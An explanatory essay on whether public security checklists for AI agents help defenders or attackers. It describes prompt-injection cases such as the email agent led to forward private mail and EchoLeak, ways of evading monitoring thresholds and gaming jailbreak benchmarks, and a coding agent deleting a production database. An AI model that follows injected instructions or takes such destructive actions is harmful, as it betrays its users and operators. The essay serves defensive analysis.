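# Public security checklists for AI agents: what they give defenders and what they give attackers

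## What a public security checklist for AI agents contains

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account. While a chatbot drafts a reply for a person to send, an agent with access to the mailbox can search old messages, write the reply and send it. An attacker who gains influence over the agent gains some influence over all of those steps. Government agencies, standards groups and security firms such as SlowMist therefore publish checklists of controls that operators of agents should put in place. A control is any measure that prevents, limits or detects harm, such as a permission limit, a filter or an approval step. These public checklists may include instructions for checking the controls, and anyone can download them, including attackers.

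### An email agent and a stranger's message

Much of the advice in these lists responds to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's emails, and one of them, from an unknown sender, contains hidden instructions. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes a version in which the instructions direct the agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. This can happen without any mistake by the user, because the model receives both the request and the stranger's email as text, with no clear boundary between trusted instructions and outside data, and can take one for the other.

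EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, worked in a similar way. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant in which the victim only asks Copilot to summarise an email thread, and the assistant uses the victim's permissions to send earlier messages and attachments outside the organisation.

An operator could try to stop the forwarding by configuring the mail server to refuse any message from the agent to an address outside an approved list. This is a deterministic control, meaning that ordinary software outside the model enforces it and handles the same request the same way every time. The stranger's text may change the model's requests, but it does not change the server's list. The operator could also pass each incoming email through a classifier, a model trained to recognise injected instructions. This is a probabilistic control, meaning that it relies on a model's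 or classifier's judgement and so fails at some rate.

If a list of approved recipients includes a wrong address, the server will allow email to that address every time, and an agent that can write only to approved recipients cannot answer a new customer. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that deterministic controls on their own may reduce an agent's usefulness too much, and suggests that developers add classifiers. It also warns against relying on detection alone while research on prompt injection is still maturing. It favours limits on tools and actions that are enforced outside the model's reasoning, so that text in an email cannot override them.

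### Five kinds of information

Conventional IT security has had checklists for much longer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formally defines them in *National Checklist Program for IT Products* (Quinn and Heiserman, 2026). A security configuration checklist is a document containing instructions, procedures or executable content for one or more of these purposes: configuring an IT product to a specific risk posture for its environment, verifying the configuration, identifying unauthorised changes, and producing artifacts that show the product's security posture. Practitioners also call such a document a hardening guide or a benchmark, so a hardening benchmark is a checklist of secure settings for a named product, such as an operating system. Quinn and Heiserman add that no checklist can make a system completely secure.

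Most lists for AI agents don't meet that definition, because they cover a whole class of systems rather than a single product that can be configured. Some name dangers and general remedies, while others are close to test scripts. How much a reader can learn from a list depends on how many of five kinds of information it includes. The email agent can illustrate each kind.

A risk on the checklist is a bare statement of what can go wrong, such as that a stranger's message can make the agent forward private mail. Defenders who had not thought of this learn what to look for, which is valuable in a young field. Attackers learn of a goal to pursue, though often not a new one, because many of the listed risks come from incidents that are already public.

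The next part is the recommended control, which in this case is to limit where the agent can send mail. A defender can build this control or demand it from a supplier. An attacker learns that a careful target probably has it and can save effort by planning for it, but does not learn whether any particular target has implemented it.

An exact rule or threshold makes that advice specific, for example "the agent may send only to addresses inside the company, and a person must approve any message with an attachment". Two engineers who read this rule will build roughly the same thing, and an auditor can check the result against it. Because the rule is exact, an attacker also knows what it allows and can shape requests to comply. How much that helps the attacker depends on what harm the agent can still do while following the rule.

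A verification test is a procedure attached to a checklist entry that shows whether the control works. For the email agent, a tester might send a message containing a harmless instruction from an outside account and check whether the agent's outgoing mail follows the rule. Without a test, the operator knows only that someone switched the control on. The test also saves attackers the work of devising their own, since they can run it against someone else's agent or rehearse on a private copy.

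The last item is the known gaps, which are the cases a control does not cover. For example, the recipient limit might cover email but not the calendar invitations that the agent can also send. Defenders need this information to add a second layer of protection or to keep certain tasks away from the agent. An attacker may use it to find the quickest way to attack a target that has not yet closed the gap.

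The information in a checklist becomes more useful to both defenders and attackers, at roughly the same rate, as it moves from the risk to the known gaps. A publisher who removes the information that would help attackers most will usually also remove something defenders badly wanted.

### The OWASP, five-country and Frontier Model Forum lists

OWASP is a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security, and its lists of ten top risks are a familiar format among developers. OWASP (2025) released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. The ten entries are:

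- agent goal hijack, in which an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do
- tool misuse, in which the agent puts a legitimate tool to harmful use
- identity and privilege abuse
- supply chain vulnerabilities, such as a tampered third-party tool
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning, in which planted content steers the agent in later tasks
- insecure communication between agents
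- cascading failures, in which one false signal spreads through linked agents
- exploitation of the trust that people place in an agent
- rogue agents

Each entry in the list has examples, prevention tips, attack scenarios and references, according to the testing company Giskard (2025). The list is most specific about the risks themselves. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) matches six of the ten entries to named incidents. For example, it matches goal hijack to EchoLeak, and rogue agents to the case in which a coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a production database. An attacker who follows security news would already have known about these incidents.

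The remedies are much broader. In his summary of key mitigations, Sotiropoulos advises operators to constrain agents with "strict tool scopes, sandboxing, and per-action approval". (A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can reach.) This advice is sound, but someone protecting an email agent must still decide which tools to allow, what the sandbox blocks, and which actions need a person's approval. An attacker learns little from it beyond the fact that careful operators restrict tools.

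OWASP puts material closer to a verification test in companion projects. FinBot, which was already in use when the list came out, is an application for testing and practising agent security skills in a controlled setting (OWASP, 2025). Attackers and defenders can both apply those skills to real agents, but FinBot does not test a user's own deployment. OWASP describes another project, the AI Security Verification Standard, as a "catalogue of testable security requirements". Its entries can be much more exact. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, cites a requirement to convert incoming text to a standard form of Unicode, the common character encoding system, before the model processes it. A tester can check that in an afternoon, but probably could not do the same for "strict tool scopes".

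On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), calls it the first guidance from the five countries specifically on agentic AI. The agencies sort the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. They illustrate each with a short fictional scenario. In one, a company gives an agent that installs software updates broad write access to its machines, and a malicious insider gets the agent to delete the firewall logs by adding that request to an ordinary update job. The agencies then recommend more than 100 practices, most of them grouped by stage: design, development, deployment and operation.

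Most entries are one line long. "Implement robust input validation and sanitisation for all agent inputs" is typical, and the agencies do not define "robust". Under another entry, several agents should agree on a moderate-stakes action, and a person should also approve a high-stakes one. Each organisation decides where moderate ends and high begins. A few entries are exact rules that a system either follows or does not. Operators should deny access to any agent or cryptographic key that is missing from a trusted registry, and should hold every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. An attacker who reads the rule about logs learns to expect a delay and a human reviewer, but would still have to find out whether the target has adopted the rule.

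The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell operators to test regularly whether an agent can get past its guardrails, monitors, approval steps and input filters, but they supply no procedure for doing so. They warn that current methods for evaluating agent security may give different results after small changes of wording, vary from one scenario to another and capture real conditions only in part, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They also warn that existing threat frameworks may miss some attacks that are unique to agents. These gaps are in the whole field's knowledge, so an attacker cannot learn from them which organisation is weak, or where. Because of the gaps, the agencies advise defenders to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

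The Frontier Model Forum brief, dated 3 June 2026, is shorter and is labelled a preliminary overview. It is organised by layer: the model, the guardrails around it, the harness (the software that manages prompts, memory and tool calls) and the tools. Much of it is as general as the government guidance, but two passages are more specific. One describes how some developers stop their agents from automatically fetching web addresses that are not already publicly indexed. Without this protection, an attacker can trick an agent into leaking private data by visiting a made-up address that contains the data.

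The other passage proposes that no agent should have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally all at once, a combination some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". The email agent has all three. Its operator can break the combination by letting it process mail only from trusted senders, by narrowing its access to the inbox, or by allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. Operators can apply the rule without a classifier or a numeric threshold, and knowing it does not give an attacker the missing capability. The brief has no test procedures, and the Forum lists the lack of standard benchmarks and adversarial testing methods for many agent security issues among the open problems. It also doubts the value of some approval steps, since users may click through them without reading.

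So all three lists sit near the top of the scale. They are detailed on risks and broad on controls, with a few exact rules. They leave testing to the reader or to companion projects, and they describe gaps in the field as a whole. This is probably partly because they have to cover so many kinds of system. Browsing agents, coding agents and email assistants differ greatly in architecture, as the Forum points out, and need different controls, so advice that fits all of them cannot be very exact about any. Such general advice limits what attackers can learn from the lists, but it also makes it hard for defenders to tell whether their work is finished.

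### A generic list and a completed assessment

The checklists described so far set out what organisations in general should do, whereas a completed assessment records what one organisation has done. It takes little to turn a generic list into an assessment, as *OWASP Agentic Top 10*, by the software vendor LatticeFlow AI, shows. It attaches controls to each of OWASP's risks, then links the controls to evaluations that a particular agent passes or fails. Goal hijack, for example, has four controls, including treating all natural-language inputs as untrusted. Only the evaluation results are specific to one system, since the risks and controls are public knowledge.

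Such records will become more common. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises organisations to build "defensible records of risk mitigation" because the firm expects compliance demands to grow. NIST's definition covers the same sort of document in conventional IT, since it includes artifacts that show a product's security posture.

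A completed assessment of the email agent might list the mailboxes the agent can read, the recipients it can write to, the share of test injections that the classifier missed, and the control that failed in March and is due for repair in June. An attacker who has only the generic list must discover all this by probing, which takes time and may set off the monitoring that the lists recommend. The decision to publish generic lists should therefore be judged separately from the decision to publish assessments, and a leak of assessments is not evidence against generic lists.

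Some documents fall between a general checklist and an assessment of a particular organisation. For example, a supplier might publish the rule its product uses to decide which links an agent can open. The rule applies to every customer who keeps the default settings, even though it includes no customer's test results. The more organisations use a product, the more a description of it resembles a partial assessment of all of them.

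People still disagree about whether publishing a generic checklist in full reduces the total harm from attacks on agents more than withholding some of the five kinds of information would. The answer depends largely on attacker uplift, which is how much a publication reduces the effort, skill or money an attacker needs, compared with what was already available. It also depends largely on how well controls hold up against an informed attacker, who knows which controls are in place and adapts to them. A publisher can use tiered release, publishing some parts of a checklist openly and giving other parts only to vetted readers or at a later date.

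## The case for publishing the whole list

The case for full publication draws on arguments that cryptographers and security researchers have made since the nineteenth century. For AI agents, full publication means releasing all five kinds of information, including the verification tests and the known gaps. Supporters can accept that attackers will learn something from the list, because they need only show that defenders gain more. They give four reasons for thinking so. First, attackers work out the controls anyway. Second, most defenders, especially small ones, need help to work them out. Third, open review corrects bad advice. Fourth, buyers, auditors and regulators need a common list to hold suppliers to account.

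### What attackers learn without the list

An attacker can learn a lot about an agent's controls just by using the agent. Many of these controls may be in the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before any conversation starts. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in OWASP's 2025 list of top risks for language model applications, says that even if the wording stays hidden, people who send messages and watch the results will "almost certainly" work out many of the prompt's restrictions.

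*The Price of Restricting Vulnerability Publications* (Granick, 2005) makes a similar argument about ordinary software flaws. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer who then directed Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that when one researcher finds a flaw, others may well have found it too. An attacker among them will keep quiet so that the vendor doesn't repair it. Restricting publication then leaves defenders uninformed while some attackers already know. Her evidence for independent discovery is thin. She cites a remark by the researcher Matt Blaze at a 2003 conference and doesn't say how often it happens. She also admits that nobody can tell whether attackers already know about a particular flaw, so presumably they sometimes don't.

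The argument is stronger for some kinds of information in a checklist than for others. Attackers can guess without reading one that a careful operator limits where an email agent can send mail. Finding out that the limit does not cover calendar invitations might take an attacker weeks, and some would never look. Supporters of full publication therefore have to justify publishing known gaps mostly by what defenders gain.

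### What defenders, reviewers and buyers gain

A criminal can specialise in one kind of attack and try it on thousands of AI agents, but a defender has to consider every kind that might reach its own. A dental practice that buys an email agent and has no security staff cannot do that research itself. OWASP (2026) reports that hundreds of experts contributed to the latest edition of its list for language-model applications, which also draws on research into thousands of incidents. Readers downloaded it more than 10,000 times in the first 48 hours. This suggests demand, but the count doesn't show how many downloads came from defenders rather than attackers, or whether anyone changed a setting.

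Granick objects to sending the sensitive parts only to trusted defenders instead of publishing them, because she sees no principled way to separate defenders from the general public. Every business wants early access, and proposals for it usually favour banks, critical infrastructure and government services. The dental practice would probably be among the last to hear. She also expects the information to leak, which would give whoever has it an advantage over everyone still waiting.

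Open review is harder to assess, because those who run a review tend to praise it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that the agentic list went through a public draft, thousands of comments and review by national cyber agencies, standards bodies and regulators. They mention countless improvements but describe none. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) gives more detail about how OWASP ranked the risks in its list for language-model applications. Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' votes. For 2026, votes carried 75% of the weight, and data from 6,639 real incidents influenced the other 25%. Voters placed misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, and it rose two places.

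Prompt injection stayed at the top of the list despite few recorded incidents. The project attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to block these attacks that few successful ones reach the public databases. That may be right, but there would also be few recorded incidents if practitioners overrated the risk. Because the project publishes its weights and reasoning, a sceptic can make that argument and propose a different ranking, whereas customers of a private list would have to take its order on trust.

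A common list also lets a buyer put the same questions to several suppliers and compare the answers. OWASP maps its entries to other frameworks, including NIST's, MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems) and CWE (a catalogue of software weaknesses), so an auditor who uses one can follow a report written for another. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft already refer to OWASP's earlier catalogue of agent threats or build it into their products.

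Publication can put pressure on suppliers too. Granick writes that vendors have historically been reluctant to take responsibility for flaws, and that many security experts think vendors issue repairs only under the threat of further disclosure. A public verification test could put similar pressure on agent makers. The dental practice, or a consultant working for it, could run the test and send the supplier the result. If the test were secret, the practice would have to rely on what the supplier told it.

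### A small secret that is easy to change

These arguments would matter less if controls stopped working once attackers knew about them. But by a classic principle, a well-designed system should not depend on attackers' ignorance. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember their key without written notes and change it when they like. The key is the word or number that sets up the cipher for one group of correspondents.

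The French army was then using a code dictionary, which was useful only while the enemy had no copy. Kerckhoffs thought the number of people involved was reason enough to reject it. If many officers carry a secret system, any battle may expose it, even if all of them are loyal. He wanted the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly, students could describe to anyone and neighbouring countries could copy.

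He also thought that officers should learn how codebreakers work, because otherwise they would make blunders that gave away the keys of even the best ciphers. Such ignorance had already caused embarrassment during the Russo-Turkish war, when a coded dispatch reached the war ministry while the official who handled such messages was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try reading it without the key, and the officer succeeded within hours. Kerckhoffs published this story along with a new method for breaking some of the most widely used ciphers of his day, much as a public checklist publishes known gaps.

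His requirements do not apply to every secret. He accepted that a few people exchanging letters for a short time could use all sorts of ingenious tricks. The strict conditions were for a system that many commanders would share indefinitely, and a control that thousands of operators copy from a public checklist is closer to that case. He also warned against counting on frequent key changes during a long campaign. A key that people could change but never do gives little protection.

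Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, gave the idea a mathematical form in 1949. He wrote encryption as E = TᵢM, where M is the message, E is the coded text and Tᵢ is the operation that key i selects. The enemy knows every possible operation and the probability that the sender will choose each key, but does not know which key the sender chose. In a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, there are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. (A large number of keys does not make a cipher strong by itself. Shannon notes that about 50 letters of coded English are usually enough to settle the solution of this one.)

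Partly to make the mathematics tractable, Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system. He also defended the assumption as "pessimistic and hence safe", and as realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system. If the enemy is unsure which of three ciphers the sender used, that choice can count as part of the key.

Kerckhoffs and Shannon offer a way to judge a design by supposing that the enemy has a full description of it and asking what still protects the message. Neither claimed that every detail must be published. Kerckhoffs required a system that would remain secure if the enemy learned how it worked, but an army may still keep such a system secret. Shannon's material first appeared in a confidential report in 1946.

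*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes open design among its principles for protecting computers. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* state this principle as "The design should not be secret." Protection should depend on a few items, such as passwords, that the owner can easily replace, so that outsiders can examine everything else. Because the principle concerns the design of a mechanism, it supports publishing how a control works, but an organisation can follow it without publishing its completed assessment.

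*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) draws a more general rule from Kerckhoffs, that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have as few as possible and they should be easy to replace. The email agent's mail server password is a good secret by this standard because the operator can issue a new one if it leaks. The gap for calendar invitations is a bad one because any attacker may find it and the operator can't replace it, so the operator should close it. The principle does not settle whether a checklist should describe the gap before most operators have closed it.

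### Code as speech and as a tool

Granick divides proposals for restricting publication into limits on who receives the information, when they receive it and what it contains. Tiered release can combine all three. Most of the argument about content concerns code, because code is both speech and a tool. A short program that demonstrates a flaw shows an engineer exactly what is wrong, but an attacker may be able to run it or build on it. She contrasts this with medicine, where explaining how to synthesise polio does not supply the tools for doing so.

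She accepts that code lets more people do harm more easily, but she does not think this justifies restrictions. Defenders also need working code to check whether a repair is effective, write rules for detecting attacks and adjust their firewalls, and a vendor who sees a working attack can find the fault sooner. Steven Lipner, then Microsoft's director of security, thought such code would probably put far more people at risk than would use it to protect themselves. They disagreed about an empirical question, and neither had a count of either group.

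Most of a checklist is speech in the ordinary sense. Advice to limit an agent's recipients is easier to defend than the publications Granick had in mind, because nobody can run it as an attack. Verification tests are closer to code, because attackers can run them too. Both Granick's defence of working code and Lipner's doubt therefore apply to the tests.

Granick also points to other sciences, where researchers publish their methods so that others can repeat the work. Ronald Atlas, then president of the American Society for Microbiology, supported some voluntary restrictions after the attacks of September 2001, but he still insisted that journals print research articles intact, because leaving out the methods would perpetuate errors. Similarly, if someone claims that a control stops prompt injection but keeps the test private, other researchers cannot repeat the test.

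Her legal argument is that rules against dangerous publications also restrict useful ones. The Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty requires countries to criminalise the distribution of programs designed mainly for unauthorised access. Early drafts had no exception for authorised security testing, and security professionals had to lobby for one. In the United States, Hewlett-Packard used a copyright law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, to threaten researchers who had published a flaw in one of its operating systems. The recording industry used the same law to threaten Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who planned to publish weaknesses in a protection scheme for digital music. These cases are more than twenty years old, but the conflict of interest remains, because a supplier that decides which of its agent's weaknesses are too dangerous to describe may also be embarrassed by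 the description.

Even so, Granick's account leaves room for delay. Many of the researchers she describes held back demonstration code while a vendor worked on a repair, and one industry group recommended waiting 30 days. She grants that waiting may help before a repair exists, provided few attackers already know of the flaw. (The legal scholar Peter Swire has modelled when disclosure helps security.) The most defensible version of full publication therefore allows a limited time for repairs, after which everyone gets the same information.

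### OWASP's advice on system prompts

OWASP applies the older principle to language models in its 2025 entry on system prompts. It advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Putting a password in the prompt is a mistake, and the password should instead be stored in a system that the model does not directly access. Ordinary software, rather than a model following its prompt, should control which users may see which records.

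In one of OWASP's examples, the prompt of a bank's chatbot reveals a limit of $5,000 a day on transactions. OWASP says that attackers can use this information to get round the limit, and that such internal rules should stay confidential. This is hard to reconcile with its advice that the prompt is not a secret, unless the prompt is the bank's only means of enforcing the limit. If the payment system rejects anything over $5,000, the bank can safely publish the figure. OWASP's main recommendation is likewise to run critical controls outside the model, in a deterministic and auditable way. It also recommends using separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access, and giving each agent only the privileges its task requires.

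The next edition came out on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Help Net Security reports that the project renamed the entry "Hidden Context Exposure" and broadened it. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists it eighth of ten. The new name suits agents better, because an agent's model also reads tool descriptions and stored notes that the user may never see. The project leads begin the 2026 list by telling developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and instead to build the surrounding system so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". Kerckhoffs similarly asked that a cipher stay secure even after the enemy had captured its design.

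### Controls without a key

Many agent controls have nothing that corresponds to a cipher's key, which is the most serious problem for the case for publishing. A model trained to refuse certain requests, or a classifier placed in front of it, contains no small secret that the operator can replace after a leak. Shannon describes a cipher with only one key as a degenerate case with no secrecy, because the enemy and the intended reader have the same information. A published filter has a similar weakness, because an attacker with a copy can test inputs against it in private until one gets through. Published tests suggest that attackers who adapt to a known filter often succeed.

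An operator could keep the choice of classifier and its settings private, and in Shannon's terms they would then be part of the key. They would make a poor key because attackers can learn about them by sending messages and watching the responses, many customers may share the same classifier, and replacing it may mean training another. Hiding these details may still delay attackers, so the claim that secrecy adds nothing is weaker for this kind of control than for a good cipher.

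The reply is that defenders should not rely mainly on such a control. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, writes that an AI system becomes untrustworthy whenever it receives input from a third party, and that current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and to limit the damage. This is possible because, as he explains, the model uses a tool by sending a structured request to the harness, which can check the request before running the tool. If the harness enforces a list of approved recipients, an attacker can know the rule, fool both the classifier and the model, and still fail to get the private mail sent to an outside address.

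This answers the objection better for some harms than for others. A stranger's message might lead the agent to send false payment details to a colleague on the approved list. The harness would allow it, so only the classifier and the colleague's judgement could prevent the harm. In this case, a detailed description of the classifier could help the attacker. The operator could require approval for messages about payments, but this would create more work for the people who approve them.

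Some operators already rely on a filter as their main protection, and they cannot rebuild their agents on the day a checklist appears. Kerckhoffs faced a similar problem when he criticised the French army's code dictionary in print while the army was still using it. He did not think this made him a bad citizen, because France's enemies might one day exploit the weakness all too easily. Someone who publishes the known gaps in today's agents has to make the same judgement, and expect operators to move to firmer controls before many attackers use the list.

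## The case for holding back part of the list

Critics of full publication usually favor a form of tiered release, in which the publisher makes the risks and recommended controls public but restricts the exact rules and thresholds, the material for verification tests, and details of any gaps that operators have not yet closed. Few want the whole list kept secret, because an operator who has never heard of prompt injection cannot defend against it, and a general warning gives most attackers little new information. For the email agent, anyone could read that an operator should limit where the agent can send mail and screen incoming messages with a classifier. Only vetted readers would get the score at which the classifier blocks a message, the collection of test emails, and the warning about calendar invitations.

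### How a published list can weaken defences

Some controls work by detecting attacks, and they become less useful when attackers can read the rule. If an operator's monitoring raises an alarm when the agent sends more than 50 messages in an hour, an attacker who knows the number can stay below it. A mail server that delivers only to a list of approved recipients still blocks messages to anyone else, even if the attacker knows about the list.

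Tests can lose value in the same way. MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks for AI systems, met this problem with its test of how well chat models withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get answers that a model would normally refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can raise a model's score without making it more robust, by training it on published test prompts or tuning it to a published scoring system. A supplier could do the same with an email agent by training it to recognise the test message in a public checklist. A dental practice that ran the test would then see the agent pass but learn very little about how it handles other messages.

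Attackers can also act on a new list sooner than some defenders can. An attacker can read it the day it appears, while the dental practice may wait months for its supplier to add the control or for a consultant to visit. The delay depends partly on who has to act. A supplier that runs the agent as an online service can add a control for every customer at once, but operators who run their own copies must each make the change, and some never will. Maple and colleagues raise a similar concern about open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can patch centrally. But restriction can add to the delay if the practice has to apply for the exact rule. The danger to slow adopters is therefore a better reason to withhold unfixed gaps and test material than to withhold rules that operators need to copy.

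Many agents also share the same model, filter and default settings, so an attack that succeeds once may succeed against thousands of operators. Maple and colleagues cite work by Zou and colleagues in which attack text transferred across models and system configurations. Their own results give some further support. They tested eight open-weight models with known jailbreak techniques from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% with ordinary harmful requests to 18.65% with requests altered using these techniques.

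The effect varied widely between models. The share of unsafe answers rose by about 21 percentage points on average in the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than before it. Those three may be robust, or they may have misunderstood the altered prompts or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Errors in the automated scoring could also account for part of the result. The benchmark excluded agents with tools, so it offers only indirect evidence about prompt injection. The results suggest that an attacker can expect some published techniques to work on some unfamiliar systems, but would still have to find out which techniques work on which systems.

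The last argument for restriction is that a list can show attackers what it leaves out. If a detailed checklist has a dozen rules about email and none about calendar invitations, an attacker may guess that many operators who followed it left the calendar open. This is plausible but speculative, and it fits poorly with the rest of the case for restriction, since deleting the known gaps from a list does not hide its omissions. It mostly counts against publishing exact rules, because a rule that names email leaves out every other channel, while advice to limit every channel through which an agent can send data leaves little uncovered. Defenders can also spot the omission, and if the list is public they can ask the publisher to correct it.

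### Where MLCommons draws the line

A publisher who accepts these arguments still has to decide what to withhold. The MLCommons paper sets out explicit rules for a benchmark, and much of its reasoning carries over to checklists. The main question is whether information only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

Maple and colleagues consider how severe a weakness is, whether attacks on it transfer to other systems, whether an attacker could use them at scale, whether anyone can patch it, and what further harm might follow. For each category of harmful content, they also ask whether the harm is reversible, whether the content has any lawful purpose, how sophisticated the likely attackers are, and whether those attackers lack information or material resources. Further description helps attackers less if they already know how to do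 something but lack the equipment.

MLCommons treated every decision to release as irreversible because nobody can recall a published result. It also judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow, rather than by the typical harm. The table shows what it decided for this release.

| Part of the benchmark | Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The classification of attacks and the broad categories tested | The specific attacks, the altered prompts and the code |
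| Scoring system | Its stages, scoring rubric, rules for violations and measured error rates | Its component models, their prompts, the decision thresholds and the rules for combining judgements |
| Results | Each model's overall grade, and results by type of harm or attack pooled across all models | Each model's results for each type of harm or attack |

MLCommons did not invent any of the attacks, so a patient reader could find them elsewhere. It withholds its selection of attacks, the code for them and the record of which ones succeeded against which model, which together could save an attacker weeks of work. MLCommons does publish which broad categories of attack succeeded most often. This helps developers decide where to look, but also gives attackers a general hint.

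MLCommons plans to publish more detail on some sensitive subjects than on others. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects never to publish more than results pooled across models, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and a lack of specialised knowledge holds most attackers back. It examined results on child sexual exploitation just as closely, but expects to publish results for individual models in a future release because child-safety experts said they would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

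It has not done so yet because one of its member organisations proposed that results this sensitive must come with margins of error. The scoring system still makes more mistakes than MLCommons' target allows, and the test used only 24 original prompts for each type of harm. Some of the material in the right-hand column is missing from the public report because it is not yet reliable enough, so an omission is not always a sign of danger.

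The same rules would apply clearly to some parts of an agent checklist. Advice to limit an agent's recipients documents a weakness. A folder of test emails that have already got past a popular filter reduces the effort of an attack. A threshold is harder to classify, because learning it might save an attacker an hour of probing, or much more if the probing would have set off an alarm. Maple and colleagues do not say how large a reduction counts as material, so two publishers could follow their rules conscientiously and release different things.

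### What 54 research teams released

MLCommons circulated its preliminary results and disclosure plan to working group members and outside experts before publishing. Researchers who build attack tools often have less help deciding what to disclose, or at least report less deliberation. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that each presented a prototype agent that uses a language model to break into computer systems. They recorded what each paper reported about ethics, release and defence.

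Twenty-one of the papers (39%) came with public source code, and another six (11%) printed the offensive prompts without the full code. An attacker could therefore directly use material from half the projects. Only four papers reported withholding the code or limiting access to it for security reasons, and 23 did not mention availability.

Thirty-one papers (57%) acknowledged dual use, meaning that the same work can serve defenders and attackers, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. Happe and Cito define a concrete countermeasure as reporting a flaw or a guardrail bypass to the company responsible, restricting access to the prototype, or giving defenders advice specific to language models. Seventeen papers (31%) gave defenders advice, but 13 of them gave generic advice, such as hardening systems, and only four (7%) gave advice specific to attacks by language models. Nine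 papers described bypassing a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's provider.

The papers do not show that teams that kept their code private were more careful. Of the 27 papers that released code or prompts, 70% acknowledged dual use, compared with 44% of the other 27. The papers that released material were also more likely to offer at least generic countermeasures (41% compared with 26%). With so few papers, these differences may not mean much, and a team that says nothing about its code may not have got round to publishing it.

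Happe and Cito measured what researchers reported, so a team that warned a provider without saying so would count as having done nothing. They also didn't try to count attacks that used the released prototypes. Still, their results support having written rules, because researchers without them seldom explained why they released what they did. The results also suggest that withholding a test script from a checklist denies attackers less if they can already download comparable tools for free. These prototypes are only partly comparable, since they attack computer systems in general and most checklists for agents concern attacks on the agents themselves.

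### Redaction in developers' reports and in law

Developers of the largest models already divide their safety reports into public and restricted parts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps online an October 2024 list of the security controls it planned for more capable models (Anthropic, 2026). It describes the controls only at a high level, explaining that it weighed transparency against the need to protect sensitive details. One planned control is the use of decoys, including fake model weights (the files that contain a trained model). An attacker who reads this learns that some we files may be fake, but not which ones.

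Anthropic's July 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy* permits redactions in its regular risk reports, mainly for legal compliance, intellectual property, privacy and public safety. The public safety category covers information that someone could exploit to cause harm. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be very general. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic listed its monitoring methods and notable security controls in the table of contents but redacted the title of one appendix. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company omitted specific monitoring weaknesses from the public version of its August report to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A publisher might therefore want to withhold such weaknesses from AI models as well as from human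 readers.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also allows such redactions. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts text must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It therefore lets a developer decline to describe a weak control without letting it knowingly describe that control as strong.

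The European Union gives its regulator more information than California does. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*) agree to publish summaries of their safety reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material that would undermine their safety and security measures. The EU's AI Office receives the whole report, including the limitations of each safety measure, and developers may redact that copy only if national security law requires it. California requires developers to keep the full text but does not require them to send it to anyone routinely.

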